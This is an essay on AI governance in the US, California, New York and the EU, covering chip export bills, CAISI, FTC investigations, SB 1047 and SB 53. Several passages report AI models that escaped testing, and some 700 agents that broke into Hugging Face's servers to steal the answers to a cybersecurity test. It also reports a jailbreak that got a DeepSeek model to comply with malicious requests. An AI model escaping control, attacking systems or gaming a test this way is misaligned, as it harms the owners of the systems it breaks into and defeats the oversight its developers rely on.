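Members of both parties have tried to reduce the executive's freedom. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and it passed the House. He argued that existing controls covered only physical exports. The November rule avoids this limit by controlling the shipment of chips to a data centre rather than the rental of its computing power. If his bill became law, BIS would have a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access, and a later administration would find it harder to abandon the idea.

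The Senate included a different proposal, the GAIN AI Act, in its defence bill in 2025. The act, led by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

Supporters of chip controls did much better a year later. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three bills to the new defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in the House, and Banks champions it in the Senate. The Chip Security Act, which the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton introduced in the Senate, would require chipmakers to make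 it possible to check where their chips are, which would reduce BIS's investigative work. The Match Act aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment, such as those of the Netherlands, with American ones.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Even though the bill was must-pass, the armed services committees could not add export controls to it without the agreement of Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for them, Banking. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

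Scott's refusal could have kept the chip bills out this year, which gave him power for a few weeks. He had less reason to use it after the election because Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on his committee and a critic of the BIS cut, is in line to become chair in January and would probably write something stricter. A different Republican chair would have faced the same prospect, so Scott himself probably influenced the wording more than the result.

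The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report that cites the South China Morning Post, reports that the defense bill contains all three bills on chip exports to China. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

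Trump could veto the whole defence bill to stop the chip provisions, but when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, Congress overrode him. It was the only override of his first term. Bessent's view that no further restrictions are needed suggests that the administration would have preferred to keep its discretion, but not that Trump would risk another override to keep it.

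The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, because BIS already refuses to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. H200s would apparently remain available case by case. The act would mainly stop Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Xi as part of a trade deal, as he did with the H200. If the bill becomes law in December, the ban could expire around June 2028 unless Congress extends it, with more than six months left in Trump's term.

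## Agencies using the powers they have

BIS could change chip policy within days because Congress had already given it the authority. Two other federal bodies have dealt with AI companies without a new AI law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows how to test advanced models but can't order a company to do anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take companies to court and make them hand over documents, but its job is to protect consumers and competition, and it has no special knowledge of AI models.

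### A testing agency without legal force

The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The department set up CAISI without an act of Congress, which was quick but meant that a later Commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or lend its staff to someone else.

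The institute depended on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and send their findings and suggestions to the company, which would decide what to do about them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, and made it the industry's main contact in government. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its work changed less than Lutnick's language suggested.

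Foreign models got more attention. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This was useful information, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, so it doesn't show that CAISI could have published an unwelcome result about an American company.

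CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may want better tests, or it may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

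CAISI still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). But it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

It does still publish guidance on methods. In late November it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, just means AI here.) Uplift is the extra ability people get from using an AI system:

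uplift = success rate with the AI − success rate without it

Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task using ordinary web searches, and 35% can do so with a model's help. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points. A good guide would help companies measure uplift the same way, but someone still has to decide how much is too much, and CAISI can't make that decision for a company. Unless results are published, outsiders also can't tell which models come close to any limit.

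### Three heads in four months

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week. Officials reportedly pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Washington Post.

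Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was technically qualified and politically acceptable. He resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no stated reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November.

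Two events shortly before Fall left suggest how little CAISI mattered to the officials above him. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The directive was a far stronger step than anything CAISI could take, and Сизов reports that CAISI was not at the centre of it. Lutnick lifted the restriction by the end of the month, saying he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. In July the White House announced a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of security flaws. The announcement named several federal bodies, including Commerce, but not CAISI.

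On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

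Each official had a reason to favour that version of events. If the Commerce official is right, Fall took a job answering to Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, and that alone could explain his short stay. The arrangement was also fragile. Cairncross lost his post in November, weeks after the plan became public, and CAISI had to adjust to another change among the officials above it.

### What the FTC can do

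The FTC enforces a law that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's claim, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably about something important enough to affect their choices.

Congress narrowed the definition of unfairness in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

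These definitions can apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive without deciding which tests a careful company should run. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that made no such promise, because it would have to prove unfairness, including an injury to consumers. That injury would be difficult to show if a model escaped from a laboratory before release, when it had no customers.

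An FTC investigation usually begins with requests for information. The commission can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or testimony. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

The FTC may then close the case, negotiate a settlement or sue. Settlements often include a 20-year order, and can affect the technology itself. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

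Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC News on the possibility of civil penalties. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can seek penalties if the company has broken a more specific rule or an earlier order. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A mild settlement with an AI company could therefore matter more than it first appears, because it would turn some of the company's promises into legal duties, with large penalties for breaking them.

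### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Trump and the companies had signed the Joint Commitment the day before, but that can't have prompted the investigation, which the FTC had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation also began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

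On 14 October the commission sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

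The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its share sale to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC named only Anthropic. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares have to warn investors about many unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expected to redesign them.

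Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, does not share the outlook of most people who want stricter AI rules. He has said that AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. He has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems. The two positions are compatible, but they could lead to very different cases, with companies accused of exaggerating dangers in one and hiding them in the other.

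*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is also part of the investigation. The FTC may only want METR's records of what the companies knew, or it may suspect METR of contributing to the panic Ferguson described. Either way, independent testers may become more careful about what they put in writing, which would harm safety.

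Anthropic predicted in its filing that it would continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demands for testimony appear to confirm this. The treatment of Burns also suggests it. But OpenAI received the same document demands, and both companies had reported incidents in which their AI agents carried out cyberattacks, so they were obvious companies to start with. The FTC says it will send demands to more organisations. If Google, Meta and xAI have comparable incidents but never receive demands, the charge of political targeting will be much stronger.

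### Why the FTC mattered more

CAISI and the FTC differ most clearly in their legal authority. A company can refuse to work with CAISI but cannot lawfully ignore the FTC, even though CAISI probably understands an escaped model much better than the FTC's lawyers do. Commerce also used legal authority in June, when it relied on export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Authority alone doesn't explain when an agency acts. The FTC sent OpenAI a demand of about 20 pages in July 2023, when Lina Khan, a Democrat, was chair, but more than two years later it had not brought a case. The law was the same in 2026, but by then there had been a series of alarming incidents and Ferguson had the president's support. He co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The FTC could give that instruction some practical effect by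 treating a concealed incident as deception if the company had told customers something different.

Ferguson's personal influence may still be modest. FTC chairs from both parties have investigated OpenAI, so a different Republican chair would probably have investigated it after the incidents of 2026. A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. Ferguson probably has more influence over which companies the FTC pursues and what it asks them to change.

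CAISI's expertise gives it influence only if a company or a more powerful official wants to listen. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep the promises in the Joint Commitment, but CAISI would be the natural choice to do the checking. If Trump gave it that job and the FTC could use its findings, CAISI's tests would have legal consequences without any new statute.

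### Career officials and appointees

People who study agencies disagree about how much politicians control them. Some argue that career officials constrain politicians because they know the work, stay longer than their bosses and can delay instructions they dislike. Principal-agent theory supports this view where the work is hard to check, and testing an advanced AI model is among the hardest kinds of work to check. Others argue that appointees direct agencies by choosing their leaders, priorities and budgets.

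Some evidence suggests that career staff matter. The FTC's interest in OpenAI continued after the presidency changed parties, which may reflect the judgement of its permanent lawyers. Dean Ball split up the AI Action Plan partly to avoid comments from career officials on matters outside their field, which suggests he thought those comments could do harm. Former officials also alerted Congress and the public to CAISI's new relationship with the White House by telling the Associated Press about it, though people tend to go to reporters when they have failed to stop something inside the government.

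The evidence for control by appointees is stronger. Burns was gone within days. At the FTC, staff lawyers can draft a civil investigative demand, but a commissioner has to sign it. In December 2025 the commission cited the AI Action Plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that the previous leadership had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case when he was in the minority, so he may have used the plan to justify what he already wanted to do. Whether he was following the plan or his own view, an appointee made the decision.

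The most visible but least important example is a change of terminology. On 29 September Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requiring the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). By the next afternoon NIST had retitled its main web page on AI *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. At NASA, top officials pushed to speed up the change while employees raised concerns (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*).

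Principal-agent theory predicts that an agency will quickly obey an order to change a name, because anyone can check whether it has done so. Such obedience is weak evidence that appointees could get a scientist to alter a test result. Appointees may not need to, since they can keep the result from being published.

These cases probably understate the influence of career staff, because when an experienced official talks an appointee out of a bad idea, there is no event for reporters to cover. Even so, career officials at CAISI seem to have the most control over how it tests models and very little over what happens to the results.

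### How independent should they be?

Critics of CAISI's move towards the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters reply that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because formal distance from the White House did not protect Burns or get CAISI a place in Gold Eagle. But influence that depends on a few senior officials can disappear when they leave, as Cairncross soon did.

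The FTC was designed to be more independent. Its commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party. But Trump removed the two Democrats in March 2025, leaving only Republicans, and in September the Supreme Court let him keep one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. Supporters of presidential control argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for what the commission does. That argument is reasonable for general priorities but much less convincing for choosing which company to investigate, since a president could use that choice to punish a critic or protect a friend. A commission without members from the other party has nobody inside it with much reason to object.

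CAISI has a different problem, because it mainly produces information and doesn't punish anyone. The Associated Press compares it with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards. A legal duty to publish test results, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker, would protect CAISI's work better than moving its staff to a different office. The White House could still choose what to test, but it would be harder to hide a model's failure.

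## California's governor and legislature

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish a safety plan and keep to it, which no federal law does. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill a year after proposing a much stricter one, SB 1047. Both bills passed the legislature by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

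### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models to write detailed rules.

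The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website about the state's AI laws. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48–16 in August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30–9.

Both sides lobbied harder than these margins suggest. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard and that the technology industry campaigned intensely against it. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and several advocacy groups. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

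Members of Congress also opposed the bill, though they had no vote on it. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Their opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported, but it is also hard to separate from the industry's, since Lofgren and Khanna both represent parts of Silicon Valley.

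Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

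Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. California legislators last overrode a governor more than 40 years ago, so Newsom was a veto player in practice as well as in law.

### How SB 53 became law

Newsom then asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so Newsom could expect the group to recommend something milder. In June 2025 the group published a report favouring transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, an approach it called "trust but verify".

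SB 53 was already moving through the legislature, and the Senate had passed an early version by 37–0. That vote is weak evidence of support for safety rules, because Senator Scott Wiener added the main ones afterwards. His office announced the change on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which credited the group's recommendations.

Wiener then narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

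| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Must publish its own plan and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
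| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but the company must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Others said they would too unless Wiener amended it further. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies put millions into a last attempt to stop it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

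### Wiener, Newsom or the times?

Newsom's stated reasons explain only part of his change from veto to signature. SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold he had criticised and adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the largest companies. It also applies regardless of whether a system is used in high-risk settings. The expert report did address his complaint about evidence. A crude threshold may also have bothered him less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, since covering the wrong company would do less damage.

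Newsom's views on regulation need not have changed. Suppose no law is at 0 on a scale of strictness, SB 53 is at 30 and SB 1047 is at 70 (the numbers are invented). A governor who prefers whichever option is closer to his ideal point will veto SB 1047 if that point is below 35, and sign SB 53 if it is above 15. A governor whose ideal point was 25 in both years would therefore have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, as Newsom did. He would also have signed any bill up to 50, so Wiener may have weakened his bill more than he had to.

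Circumstances had also changed since 2024, when Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. By September 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the institute, and Congress had come close to blocking state AI laws without replacing them. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) stressed the lack of a federal framework, but he had already accepted in his veto message that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. A more important change may have been that several leading companies were by then publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which made SB 53 easy for them to accept.

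The best evidence would be dated drafts showing who asked for each cut. The removal of audits was Newsom's doing if his staff demanded it, but he mattered less if they were content with audits and trade groups or wavering legislators objected. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which confirms that they negotiated but doesn't show what they negotiated over. It would also help to know whether Newsom's office offered terms for SB 1047 in August 2024 and Wiener refused them.

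Sending the governor the same bill twice would show whether the decision depended on the bill's text or on the political circumstances, but legislators rarely do this. A new governor takes office in January 2027, and a bill restoring audits would then be a fair test of whether the limit on what the governor would sign was particular to Newsom.

For now, it seems most plausible that Wiener was the reason California had a frontier AI bill to debate in 2024, and that the governor's veto was the reason the eventual law was so weak. Another Democratic governor would have faced the same pressure from companies and members of Congress, so much of the veto's effect was probably due to the office rather than the individual governor.

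### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Written by Assembly member Alex Bores, it would, like SB 1047, have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill this way in December 2025, after negotiating a version much closer to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the maximum first-offence penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

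Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* says the bill was "severely weakened" just before Hochul signed it, apparently at the request of technology investors and executives. Bores, who was running for Congress, instead emphasised that she had still signed it, days after Trump's order threatening states that had such laws.

Two governors therefore reduced two strict bills to roughly the same law, which suggests that the office and the pressures on it mattered more than either governor's personality. But the cases aren't independent, because Hochul could copy a law that Newsom had already signed. The New York case also shows that California could have had its law a year earlier, without a veto, if Newsom had been willing to accept something like SB 53 in 2024 and had persuaded Wiener to amend SB 1047 before it passed.

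### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards it had promised in its published framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but didn't say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and requires only that the company follow it and be honest about it.

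A larger gap became clear that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped. About 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Mission Local. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

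The likely reason is that the bill defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under the bill as amended in September 2025, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 also covered models acting on their own in ways that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it might have required a report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener has called the gap a mistake.

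California still acted against OpenAI through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, whom voters elect separately from the governor. He opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and sued in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

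SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's older consumer protection laws also ban misleading the public. If Bonta could have brought essentially the same case under those laws, the suit is weak evidence that SB 53 made a difference.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), so outsiders can't easily check how companies are complying. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first anonymised summary of these reports by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, so he has reasons to think well of the law. This makes the report's criticism more persuasive than its praise.

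### What a governor can do alone

In September 2023, two years before he signed SB 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to study AI's risks. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence of events in North Carolina. The study drew on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and on 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina.

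California's executive measures covered the state's own use of AI, for example in deciding who qualifies for benefits. By September 2025 they required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and set up oversight teams. A year later, no measure in the documents gave residents a specific right to challenge a decision made with AI. Two bills with enforcement provisions, including one that would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, had been stuck in committee since spring 2025.

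Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this partly to legal authority. A governor can tell agencies to list their systems, but only a statute can create new rights that people can enforce in court. Capacity also mattered, because an existing office can keep an inventory, while a complaints process needs new staff. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

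Party politics may explain some of the delay, because North Carolina has a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of AI law. In 2024, before the executive measures, the legislature made AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children a crime. Legislators seem to move faster when a harm has an obvious victim and offender.

The difference in authority matters more for frontier AI, because a governor's orders, like a president's, don't by themselves bind private companies. To make OpenAI publish a safety plan, Newsom needed the legislature to pass a bill introduced by Wiener or another legislator.

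### Why a state law reaches the whole country

Newsom's office says California has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and the world's fourth-largest economy. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to follow SB 53 to do business in California, and few companies would give up that market to avoid the law's publication requirement.

Compliance also affects people outside California, because companies rarely train a separate model for each state and anyone can read a safety framework on a website. If a company breaks a promise in its framework, California's attorney general can seek penalties even if most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

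Other states can also copy the law, as New York and Illinois have done. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Congress could still override SB 53, but conservative support of this kind may make that less likely. SB 1047 would have imposed much stricter duties on the same companies, so Newsom's veto also changed what customers in the other 49 states could expect from them.

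## Officials in Brussels and Beijing

Governor Gavin Newsom could stop California's SB 1047 on his own. Nobody in the European Union has that power over an EU law, while in China, Communist Party leader Xi Jinping has far more power than any American governor. Comparing the EU and China with the United States helps show how far the American findings depend on American institutions.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

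The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. Voters elect the European Parliament directly, while ministers represent the 27 national governments in the Council. Both bodies can amend a proposal, and they must agree on the same text. Negotiators for all three institutions usually settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Parliament gave them a strong mandate by adopting its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28.

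France, Germany and Italy nearly undid this. By November 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models. The three governments then opposed binding rules for models, and Parliament's staff walked out of a meeting. The governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, their leading AI start-ups. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

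The Council's voting rules gave the three governments a strong position. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking one takes at least four governments representing more than 35%. The three had roughly these shares:

Germany 19% + France 15% + Italy 13% = 47%

France, Germany and Italy had more than enough of the EU's population for a blocking minority but were one country short, so any fourth government, even Malta's, could have completed it. Germany was the most important of the three because, without it, France and Italy would have had only 28% of the population and would have needed a large ally such as Poland as well as a fourth country.

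The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, including one session of about 22 hours. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, so the three governments got a little of what they had wanted.

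France held out for several more weeks. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced at the end of January 2024 that his government would support the text, which left France with little chance of blocking it. All 27 governments approved it on 2 February. The result was a compromise between the two sides, as the weighted-average model that did well on earlier EU decisions would predict.

### Did individuals matter less?

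Benifei and Tudorache probably changed the outcome less than their prominence suggests, because any other negotiators would have had the same mandate from Parliament. But the two had to choose what to give up, and they accepted more police use of facial recognition than Parliament had voted for while keeping binding rules on models. Negotiators who cared more about limiting police surveillance might have given up the binding rules instead.

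Wissing's announcement mattered more, but he spoke for a three-party coalition that had argued over the Act for months. Another German minister could hardly have kept the coalition supporting the French position for long, since many of its members wanted the law.

Tsebelis's theory predicts this pattern for a system with so many veto players. Under the theory, the distance between their positions also matters, and the EU's next AI law shows how much. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to final approval. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended it, took about seven, although the same institutions had to agree.

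The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, mainly to postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Without the omnibus, those duties would have taken effect in August 2026, although industry and many governments thought companies were not ready for them. Parliament approved the omnibus in mid-June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

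The omnibus also simplified duties for smaller organisations and banned AI tools that make sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Like the rules on general-purpose models, it shows that the Commission's sole right to propose laws gives it less control over the result than it might seem.

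Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That is a reasonable criticism of the changes to the high-risk rules, which companies will still have to follow eventually. The omnibus changed little for frontier models, because the duties on their developers had applied since August 2025 and stayed in place.

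The EU's new interest in lighter rules is in line with the priorities of Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who had made cutting regulation a priority in many fields. The commissioner responsible also changed in 2024, when Thierry Breton, who had defended the model rules in 2023, left and Henna Virkkunen took over the subject. But von der Leyen was president under both, so Breton would probably have faced the same pressure if he had stayed.

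### The AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. One of its first jobs was to organise the code of practice. It chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners commented. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who had supported SB 1047, helped lead the work on safety.

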